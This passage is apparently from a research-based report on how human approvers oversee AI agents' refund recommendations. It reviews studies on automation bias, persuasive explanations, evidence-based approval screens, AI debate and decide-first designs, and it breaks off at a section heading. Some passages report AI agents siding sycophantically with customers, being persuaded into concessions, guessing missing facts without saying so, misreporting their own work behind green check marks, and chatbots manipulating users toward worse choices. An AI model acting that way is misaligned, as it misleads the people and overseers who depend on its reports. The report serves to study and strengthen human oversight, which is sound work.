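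A more accurate agent can make approvers less vigilant because they find errors less often. If an approver spends five minutes checking each case and the agent is wrong in one case out of ten, the approver finds an error about every 50 minutes. If the agent is wrong in one case out of a hundred, they find one about every eight hours. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Bastani and Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant therefore rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A company might still prefer the better agent because it makes fewer errors, but it shouldn't expect approvers to catch the same share of them.

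### Do written reasons help?

Summary A bases its recommendation on the fact that the customer reported the fault within 30 days. Giving a reason could help an approver spot a bad recommendation, or it could make a bad recommendation more convincing.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the second effect. In the online study, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some also read an explanation of the prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

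People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. Their accuracy didn't improve, apparently because they followed wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. The analysis of wrong predictions was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in agreement. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive raised agreement less than neutral ones did, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. A company therefore can't assume a recommendation is harmless just because the agent explains it neutrally.

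*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on a different task, logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. When the AI gave only its answer, people agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When it also explained its reasoning, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, still less than half. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

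One likely reason for the difference is that a logic question contains everything needed to check an explanation, so a reader who follows the argument can find the faulty step. In the prediction task, an explanation could sound sensible and still be wrong about a particular student, without the reader being able to tell. Refund cases include both kinds of error. If the agent gave as its reason that day 41 fell within a 30-day limit, the reader could see the mistake. But the reader couldn't tell from the reason in Summary A that the phone call was unproven. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also describes earlier findings on explanations as conflicting.

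An AI can persuade people to choose a wrong answer even when they could work out the right one. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people online choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. The effect on approvers may be smaller, because they usually just read a summary, whereas these people could talk with the chatbot.

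### The cost of ignoring good advice

Overruling a recommendation can also lead to errors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An approver who rejects a good recommendation to refund can deny a customer money that the company owes, and the customer may have to complain again to get it.

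Suppose 100 customers ask for $240 each, and 80 of the requests are justified. An approver who judges alone is right 80% of the time on both kinds of request, so they approve 64 of the justified requests and 4 of the 20 unjustified ones. The agent is right 90% of the time on both kinds, so it recommends approving 72 justified requests and 2 unjustified ones. An approver who always follows the agent makes half as many mistakes on each kind of request as one who judges alone.

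Customers who argue with the agent can change which kinds of errors it makes. Those with no right to a refund have the most reason to argue, and an agent that gives in easily is unlikely to refuse a justified request. Suppose the agent still makes ten errors in 100 requests, but all ten are approvals of unjustified requests. It is still right 90% of the time, but an approver who follows its recommendations now approves half of the 20 requests that policy rules out.

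| Approver | Justified requests approved | Unjustified requests approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 |
| Follows the agent, errors spread evenly | 72 of 80 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 90 |
| Follows the agent, errors all on unjustified requests | 80 of 80 (100%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 90 |

The word "approve" has also become weaker evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often the agent recommends approval for justified requests than for unjustified ones:

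strength of "approve" = share of justified requests recommended for approval ÷ share of unjustified requests recommended for approval

An agent with evenly spread errors recommends approving 90% of justified requests and 10% of unjustified ones, a ratio of 9. The persuaded agent recommends approving 100% and 50%, a ratio of 2. Before any advice, the odds that a request is justified are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A recommendation to approve raises them to 36 to 1 if it comes from the agent with evenly spread errors, but only to 8 to 1 if it comes from the persuaded agent. A recommendation to refuse is more reliable from the persuaded agent, because it never refuses a justified request. Both agents are 90% accurate, so an approver who knew only their accuracy would miss both differences.

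Following the persuaded agent can be better than judging alone, even though it costs the company $2,400 in unjustified refunds instead of $960. An approver who judges alone also refuses 16 justified requests, worth $3,840 to the customers. Following the agent leads to six more wrong approvals but 16 fewer wrong refusals, so it is worse only if a wrong approval is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

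The approver could also accept the agent's refusals and judge its proposed approvals independently. With the persuaded agent, they would approve 64 justified requests and only 2 unjustified ones, if they were still right 80% of the time on the cases that had fooled the agent. That assumption is doubtful when the approver's information comes from the agent's own summary. Hiding the recommendation until the approver has decided would remove the word "approve", but an approver who read the rest of Summary A would still think that the phone call had happened.

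## Approval screens that show the evidence

An approver who reads Summary A needs a way to find out that the phone call is only a claim. Since approvers may not read a full case file, the approval screen could show only the few facts that the decision depends on, each with its source. The screen can take record facts directly from company systems, quote the policy clause exactly, and add source links from statements to the messages or records that support them. It can also show gaps in the evidence, for example with the line "no record of this call".

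### Facts copied from company systems

An agent can get a price or a date wrong when writing it into a summary. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, which avoids this by having the language model write the name of a database field wherever a value should go. Ordinary software then fills in the value, and readers can point at a number to see which field it came from. In a check on summaries of basketball games, the model chose the right field more than 99% of the time.

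SymGen protects the accuracy of the values but not of the words around them. In the headphones dispute, software could copy the $240 price and the day 30 return deadline from the records. It couldn't do the same for "day 5", because no record contains a call on that date. If the screen highlighted every value that came from a record, "day 5" would be the only one without a highlight.

A figure can also come from the right record but the wrong field. *Finbot* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that answers questions about payments. If a customer paid $200 and later got $50 back, the statement "Refund amount: $200" uses a real figure from the right record, but it is the payment amount. Finbot therefore checks that each figure comes from the field the statement is about. The developers tested this on 60 statements in which they had swapped in real figures from the wrong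 field or record. Checking only the record caught 12 of the errors, and checking the field as well caught all 60.

The developers wrote these tests themselves and haven't tried Finbot with real customers or staff. In another test, Finbot's checks blocked 16 of 29 correct first drafts by a language model. An approval screen can avoid this problem by showing the fields as a list, without sentences. Nandi and colleagues haven't tested whether Finbot's written answers have any advantage over such a list.

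Neither method helps if the software opens the wrong record. If the headphones customer had bought two pairs, the screen could show an accurate date and price for the wrong pair. In simulations with eight candidate payments, choosing the most likely one after a few questions led to the wrong payment 21% to 26% of the time. Asking the simulated customer to confirm the choice reduced this to between 2% and 4%.

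### Quotes and source links

Copying the policy clause word for word protects the approver from an agent that invents or misstates a rule. Exact quotes are also quicker to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), people took over 40% longer to check a sentence against its source when it paraphrased the source than when it quoted it.

Approval screens should show the quotes directly, because people seldom open links. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students' rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Approvers have more reason to check than these students did, though they may also be busier. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested showing relevant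 excerpts from the sources to make checking easier.

Software that adds source links to a finished summary can link to the wrong passage. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which software found likely source sentences for each summary sentence and people judged whether they supported it. The links were better when a language model had rewritten sentences extracted from the source than when it had summarised the source freely. Even with the rewritten extracts, people judged only 58.9% of the summary sentences about disasters to be fully supported by the linked sentences, and roughly three-quarters or more in two other sets of documents. The tests used GPT-3.5 in 2023, so current systems may do better.

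A correct link can also mislead. The statement that the customer reported a fault by phone on day 5 would link to the customer's own message, the closest match in the conversation. An approver who follows the link will find the same claim and may take it as confirmation. The screen therefore has to show whether a source is the customer or a company record.

### Gaps in the evidence

An agent may guess when information is missing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people used an agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of the six got the right answer.

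The same researchers then compared three hand-made displays of an agent's work. People caught 65% of the wrong answers with a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested the displays on different tasks. One participant preferred the list because it was the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find.

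People can also put effort into checking and still miss important evidence. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what AI agents had produced, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They felt about equally confident on every task, although they were much better at finding defects in some than in others. A company often knows in advance which evidence matters for a refund, so its software can look for that evidence every time and report exactly where it looked. The approver then doesn't have to think of it.

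The approver still has to decide what a gap in the evidence means. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a test in which an agent assessed a request to backdate a subscription refund. A complete search found no record of a cancellation, and the agent reported that it was blocking the refund, when the expected answer was to defer the decision. Approvers could make the same mistake if their screen offers only "approve" and "refuse". For the headphones, a third button could let the approver ask the customer for a phone bill.

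### An experiment with four approval screens

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much a screen's design changes decisions. In their main example, a user asks an AI agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and then asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by learning where the file's contents came from. The approver of the headphones refund likewise needs to learn where the agent got the phone call from.

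The researchers assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's rules and a full chronological log of the agent's actions.

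The fourth screen had the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of the action. In the invoice example, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send the attachment to the auditor. It highlighted the log entries that supported this and left people to judge whether the action broke the rules. The design takes such statements from a separate record of the agent's actions, never from the agent's own account.

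| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Rules and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The two approval columns show the unjustified and justified approval rates. A higher workload score means people found the task more demanding. The extra information took time to read, so an approver who handled 200 requests a day would need almost an hour more with the last screen than with the first.

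Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The first two screens didn't show the user's rules, so people may have approved some unsafe requests because they couldn't see what the user had forbidden. The third screen added both the rules and the log, so the experiment didn't separate their effects. Approvers in a refund queue usually know the policy already, so they might benefit less from the added information.

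The benefit of organising the facts by consequence is uncertain. The researchers estimated that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026), people checked summaries faster and more accurately with a guided spatial layout of the evidence than with a linear one, which gives some support to the general idea.

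Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, probably far more than in most refund queues. If only 10 of every 100 requests were unjustified and approvers behaved as the volunteers did, those using the short description would approve 5.5 unjustified requests and refuse 7.5 justified ones. Those using the consequence screen would approve 2.4 unjustified requests and refuse 12.8 justified ones. They would make more mistakes in total, about 15 compared with 13, so the consequence screen would be better only if a wrong approval were at least 1.7 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

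This calculation is rough. The volunteers approved 110 of 120 legitimate requests with the first screen and 103 with the last, a difference that could be due to chance. People may also pay less attention when unsafe requests are rare.

The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and didn't preregister their analyses. The requests concerned email, documents and purchasing, and none involved customer disputes. The most important limit for case summaries is that the experiment didn't include wrong consequence statements. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect statement could itself cause automation bias, and they call studying wrong or incomplete statements a necessary next step.

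Such errors are likely in practice. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software detected 107 of 120 rule-breaking actions, missed seven and reported too little evidence for the other six. It was less reliable when its records were incomplete, as a company's are when staff forget to log calls. It then detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 86% when the records were complete.

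### Quoted evidence in debt cases

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (May 2026), tested an AI assistant on decisions that more closely resemble refund approvals. In California, companies that buy unpaid debts often sue the debtors, and fewer than 9% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. If a defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win uncontested. Court staff have a few minutes to check the company's documents against about a dozen legal requirements. Like refund approvers, they judge an account from someone who wants money, usually with nobody arguing the other side.

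For each requirement, the Stanford assistant first retrieves the most relevant pages of the case file. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the quotes and tables needed to check the requirement. Ordinary software then looks for each extract in the file, replaces it with the exact original text and discards any extract it can't find. After this check, GPT-4.1 writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and an explanation that cites the remaining extracts. Reviewers can open the original page with the cited passage highlighted.

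Earlier research that the team cites found that models made fewer unsupported claims when they selected evidence before writing than when they produced the answer and citations together. The method shows that a quote is in the file, but not that it is true. If an agent used the method on the headphones dispute, the customer's sentence about the phone call would pass the check.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. Students who worked with the assistant judged about 93% of requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for those who worked without it, a gain of 4.9 percentage points. They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

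The table shows how the results differed by requirement. The numbers of defects caught follow from the percentages that the researchers published.

| Requirement | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Defects caught without assistant | Defects caught with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and legal time limit | 78% | 88% | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 91% | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
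| Requested sum matches the complaint | 90% | 90% | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 99% | None to catch | None to catch |

Students with the assistant missed more defects than students without it on two requirements, the debtor's address and the balance. For both, students had to check whether sworn evidence supported something the company alleged, much as an approver has to check whether a record supports the customer's claim. The difference was only two defects on one requirement and one on the other, so it may be due to chance.

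The assistant clearly helped students catch more defects on only one requirement, whether the requested sum matched the complaint. On the other six together, students caught 70 of 86 defects without the assistant and 69 with it. Their accuracy on those requirements improved because they wrongly rejected fewer valid cases. In a refund queue, this would mean approving a larger share of justified refunds and about the same share of unjustified ones. The study may overstate the assistant's benefit, because the software marked any requirement as satisfied if a student ran out of time, and students without the assistant were slower.

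The recommendations and the quotes appeared together, so the study can't separate their effects. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Students could therefore have achieved almost the whole improvement by accepting every recommendation without reading the quotes. They didn't always do this, since their accuracy differed from the assistant's on some requirements.

### Evidence without a recommendation

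In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people online judged whether sentences written by AI were accurate. Another AI system had searched the web, selected quotes, written out its reasoning and given a verdict, and different groups saw different parts of this work. The main comparison covers 280 difficult sentences, on which the system's verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

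People without help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw only the search results and quotes. When the system's hidden verdict was correct, the search results and quotes raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they did no detectable harm (accuracy was 61.5% without them and 64.0% with them). People who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the system was right, but did worse than people without help when it was wrong. Overall, they were not clearly more accurate than people without help.

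The researchers later repeated the study with the same pool of participants, who had become better at the task. The quotes no longer made a detectable difference, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. Approvers who handle refunds every day may be more like this practised group.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study at Australia's national science agency, also compared source text with AI explanations. Participants checked details that an AI had extracted from articles, and the researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. People who saw three relevant passages were faster than people with the full article and about as accurate. Those who saw an AI explanation were also faster, but less likely to notice errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones.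 An agent that has already promised a refund is in a close to identical position when it writes its case summary. For complicated answers, there were signs that the full article worked better than either the passages or the explanation.

Both studies suggest leaving the recommended decision off the screen and showing quotes instead. But those quotes came from web pages and articles, whose writers had no stake in the participant's answer, whereas the most relevant quote in the headphones dispute comes from the person asking for the money.

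### Faster checks and false confidence

A display can make checking easier and raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that linked each of a task's requirements to screenshots and text from the agent's work. A green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met the requirement. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged four answers with this display and four with an older one that listed the agent's steps. Half of the answers were wrong.

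Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer with the new display and 271 with the old one. But the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They were more confident in these mistakes with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The study was small, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

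The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed. They had based the marks on the agent's account of its work, so a requirement could have a check mark because the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. In the headphones dispute, a check mark beside "fault reported within 30 days" would be worse than no mark if it relied only on the customer's word.

SymGen had a similar effect on the 60 people who tried it. When they could see which field each number came from, they checked summaries 20% faster and felt 5% more confident, but found no more errors. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence screen than with the log. To judge a new screen, a company therefore has to count approvers' mistakes rather than ask whether they feel faster or more certain.

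### The headphones dispute, field by field

Intercom's approval card already shows customer data from company systems. The screen below is a made-up example that adds the other features. Software fills in every field except the customer's claim, where the agent selects an exact quote from the conversation.

| Field | What the approver sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed concession | Refund of $240 | Payment request |
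| Order | Headphones, $240. Today is day 41. The returns window closed on day 30. | Order system |
| Policy | "We refund a faulty item if the customer reports the fault within 30 days. Otherwise, staff may offer a goodwill credit of up to $50." | Policy document, with a link |
| Customer's claim | "The headphones are faulty, and I phoned you about it on day 5." | Customer's message, with a link |
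| Record of the call | No call found in the support-line log for days 0 to 30 under the customer's registered number. Staff sometimes forget to log calls. | Call log |
| Effect of approval | This would pay $240 for a fault report that appears only in the customer's message. | Fixed wording that appears when the search finds no call |
| Earlier concessions | Two goodwill refunds this year | Payment system |
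| Decision | Approve $240, give a credit of up to $50, ask for proof of the call, or refuse | Approver |

Summary A's main error was presenting the customer's claim as fact. That error would be easy to see on this screen, because the claim appears in the customer's own words next to the failed search. The screen also shows the missing call record and the goodwill refunds, which Summary A omitted. The agent can't misstate the price, the deadline or the policy, because it doesn't write those fields. The screen has no field for the sick child or the threatened review. It includes no recommended decision, and giving a $50 credit is as easy as approving the full refund.

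The software could show earlier refunds only after the approver has chosen to give a credit, so that they don't count against a customer who is owed the $240.

The screen can't establish whether the call took place. If the customer did phone and nobody logged it, an approver who treats the empty log as proof that there was no call will refuse a justified refund. Volunteers in the four-screen experiment approved slightly fewer legitimate requests as the screens became more informative, which suggests the risk is real, although the decline could be due to chance. The button for requesting proof should reduce this risk, but honest customers would have to wait.

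The search can also miss a call that the customer made from another phone, such as a partner's, so the field shows which number the software searched. If the agent never asked which phone the customer used, the approver may have to ask.

The agent still chooses which quote to show, and its choice can mislead the approver. Suppose the customer later wrote that the call might have been on day 35, after the deadline. The quote on the screen would be exact, but the approver would discover the problem only by opening the link and reading on.

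The company also has to decide in advance which facts get a field. If the manufacturer had recalled these headphones, or another policy clause covered known defects, the customer might be owed a refund whether or not they phoned. This screen would not show either fact. The company could add a free-text field for unexpected facts, but the agent would have to fill it in, which would bring back the risk of lost attribution.

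## Changing who writes the summary and when it is read

Even a screen that takes most of its content from company records needs some text that a language model writes or selects. Many companies will also want to keep a written summary because it is quick to read. They can change which system writes the summary, what it must contain and when the approver reads it.

### A writer that did not negotiate

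A company can reduce the influence of the agent's earlier promises by having a second system write the summary. In the headphones dispute, this system would receive the customer's messages, the agent's questions, the policy and the results of the record searches, but not the agent's recommendation or its $240 offer. The approver still needs to know about the offer, because the company may decide to honour it. Ordinary software could copy that message onto the approver's screen.

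Chatbots tend to side with the person they are talking to, which is a reason not to let the agent write the summary. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people worked on common choice problems, and some discussed each problem with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's initial leaning than one that opposed it. It gave significantly more supporting arguments in 23 of the 30 tasks and significantly more opposing ones in only one. In a dispute, the agent is talking to the customer, so an agent with the same tendency would be more likely to mention that staff sometimes forget to log calls than that the log is empty. The tendency may be weaker in agents that work for a company, since the study's chatbots were helping people with their own decisions.

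A system that only reads the finished conversation doesn't have to please the customer, but it can still report the claimed phone call as fact. Ramnath and colleagues found that even summaries of finished conversations lost attribution, though the model had no promise to keep. A second system built on the same model as the agent may also be persuaded by the same arguments, as the two agents in Project Vend were.

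*LLM Wardens* (2026) studies a related arrangement in which a second language model, the warden, reads a conversation where an AI may be trying to persuade a human or simulated person. After each turn, the warden either sends that person a private warning or stays silent. Refund disputes differ because a human customer is trying to persuade an AI, and the approver gets involved only afterwards. A closer test would have the agent and a separate system summarize the same conversations, including some in which the agent had already promised a refund, and count the errors in each set of summaries.

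The extra processing probably costs little compared with an approver's time. A bigger drawback is that the second system may misunderstand an exchange if the company has removed too much of it. If the customer accepted an offer with "yes, that's fine", the reply makes no sense without the offer.

### A form with separate places for claims and records

A fixed form is meant to reduce lost attribution and omissions. The field-by-field screen for the headphones is a strict version where software fills in almost everything. In a looser version, a language model fills in four boxes: the customer's claims, the record facts, the policy and what remains unknown. The last box is the most useful addition, because neither an ordinary summary nor an automatic fact-check has an obvious place for unknowns. In this case, the model would record there that nobody knows whether the customer phoned on day 5,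 and that the company has searched only for calls from the customer's registered number.

The form makes some errors worse. If the model puts the claim about the phone call in the box for record facts, the heading makes it look more reliable than it would in a paragraph. The company could have software reject any entry in that box that doesn't come with a record. Stating the truth in another box may not be enough, since adding true permissions did little to help Chu's agents.

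An experiment on emergency calls gives some support for describing a case without recommending a decision. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of advice came as a descriptive flag, which labels something about the case without saying what to do, their decisions stayed unbiased. The experiment didn't test a form with separate boxes, so it supports leaving out the recommendation more than it supports that layout.

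### The best case for each side

A summary can also argue both ways. For the headphones, it might read:

> **For the refund:** The customer says they reported the fault by phone on day 5, within the 30-day limit. Staff sometimes forget to log calls, so the missing record doesn't rule the call out.
>
> **Against the refund:** The company has no record of a call, and the customer has given no other evidence of one. Unless they reported the fault in time, policy allows only a goodwill credit of up to $50.

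This targets people's tendency, measured by Brenner and colleagues, to lean towards the side whose arguments they have read. Most of the relevant experiments come from research on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, participants questioned two AI advisors that argued opposite sides, and in others they questioned a single advisor that argued for the right answer about half the time.

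| Advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposing advisors | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One advisor | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The single advisor's average depends heavily on how often the advisor was right. Based on calculations from the published figures, people reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the advisor argued for it, and in about 37% when the advisor argued against it. If people had responded the same way, a single advisor who was right more than about 70% of the time would therefore have beaten the debate. Many companies' agents may be right more often than that.

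An agent that submits only the concessions it wants to grant argues for approval every time, whether or not the request is justified. If approvers reacted as these judges did, they would approve about 84% of justified requests and 63% of unjustified ones. With a two-sided summary, they would approve about 70% and 30%, assuming that debate works equally well for both kinds of request. The approval rate for unjustified requests would fall by about half, but more customers would lose money the company owes them. These estimates are rough because the judges were assessing scientific claims, could question the advisors, and had sessions that lasted about 11 minutes on average, far longer than an approver would spend on a short text.

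Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a format closer to a summary. People read a finished debate, with three short turns per side, about a little-known scientific or technical development. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while a single advisor made no detectable difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Even after the debate, people did only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. AI judges didn't reliably benefit, so a company with an AI approver couldn't count on a similar improvement.

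Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments with mixed results. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text when they lacked full access to the information. But debate beat a single advisor when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. An approver's position is similar to the judge's, because the system that writes the summary has read the conversation and the approver usually hasn't.

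Another approach lets the approver pick a possible decision, and the software then shows the evidence for and against it without necessarily recommending anything. Miller proposed this as "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). An approver could select "pay $240", read both sides, and then do the same for the $50 credit. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this approach with ordinary AI recommendations. People who saw evidence for and against each option relied less on wrong advice, took about as long, and made better decisions on a measure that also accounts for confidence.

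Having an AI argue against whatever people already think seems to work less well. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI "devil's advocate" challenged the majority view in a group but had limited effect on how well the group used AI advice. Participants also tended to treat the AI as a person, which the experimenters thought might have made them feel challenged and less willing to discuss the question.

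The main drawback of a two-sided summary is that it can make a weak case look credible. If another customer's day-5 call is on record, a model told to write the best case against the refund still has to find an argument, and might bring up earlier goodwill refunds. In the COVID-19 experiment, between 12% and 20% of judgments that were right before a debate were wrong after it, depending on how confident people had been. A company could let the model write "no case under the policy" for either side.

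### Deciding before reading the recommendation

Asking approvers to judge a case before they see the agent's recommendation is meant to reduce both anchoring and automation bias. In the headphones case, the approver would see the customer's quote, the result of the call search and the policy, then enter an amount or ask for proof. The software would then show the agent's recommendation and let the approver change their answer.

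This is one of several designs known as "cognitive forcing", which interrupt people so that they think before accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea from medicine and tested it on AI advice. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

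| What people saw | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion immediately | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% without them. The forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy people had lost by following wrong advice. Accuracy over all questions barely changed, so people must have done slightly worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so deciding first may be no better than a short wait. People rated the forcing designs as more complex and tended to resist wrong advice best with the systems they liked and trusted least.

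Professionals who decide first may still move towards the AI's answer afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final answer. In the statistical model of these answers, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. The final answers moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this made them more accurate. With the same weights, an approver who first decided on $50 and then read a recommendation of $240 would end up at about $133. In an experiment described in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed with an AI less often, which helps only when the AI is wrong. They also found the AI less helpful.

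Some newer results are less encouraging about forcing people to think harder. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people used chatbots that tried to manipulate their choices, for example by steering them to a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Without any protection, people followed the chatbot 71.7% of the time. A warning at the relevant moment reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from no protection. The paper also cites research by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies. Responding to a warning is different from judging a case before reading the summary, so the experiment doesn't rule out asking reviewers to judge first. But a plain line beside the headphones claim, such as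 "only the customer's message mentions this call", may work better than a compulsory text box.

Summary A would mislead an approver even without its recommendation, so the summary itself should come after the quotes and records. The shopping experiment in *First Impressions* supports this order. Its 278 participants rated products after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in either order. The summary moved their opinion by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, but about 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them.

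Deciding before reading the summary makes every case slower, so a company might require it only for large concessions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists an independent first judgement among the known safeguards, along with requiring a written reason for either agreeing or disagreeing with the AI.

### Instructions to keep the tone neutral

The easiest remedy, which targets framing, is to tell the summariser to avoid emotional language and cover both the claims and the records. For the headphones, the instruction might require dates and amounts without words such as "only" or "already", and the speaker's name beside every claim. Alessa and colleagues found in their tests that general instructions to be unbiased did little to help.

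Such instructions can also have side effects. *CogBias* (2026) tested language models on questions designed to reveal biases in judgement. Averaged over three models, debiasing instructions raised accuracy from 17.7% to 24.3% on questions about framing, but lowered it from 30.8% to 19.2% on questions about negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight. If the same happened with summaries, an instruction to remove loaded words could lead a model to give an angry customer's complaints too much or too little emphasis. The study didn't test summaries, so its results are only a reason to test an instruction before using it.

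Research on neutral summaries has concentrated on political news. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a dataset that groups liberal, centrist and conservative articles about the same event, and calls it the only one available for the task. In a refund dispute, the summariser often has only one person's account and nothing to compare it with. The paper's software scores summaries partly on how emotionally arousing their words are, so leaving out a frightening complaint could improve a summary's score even if the complaint were true.

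### What removing emotion can remove

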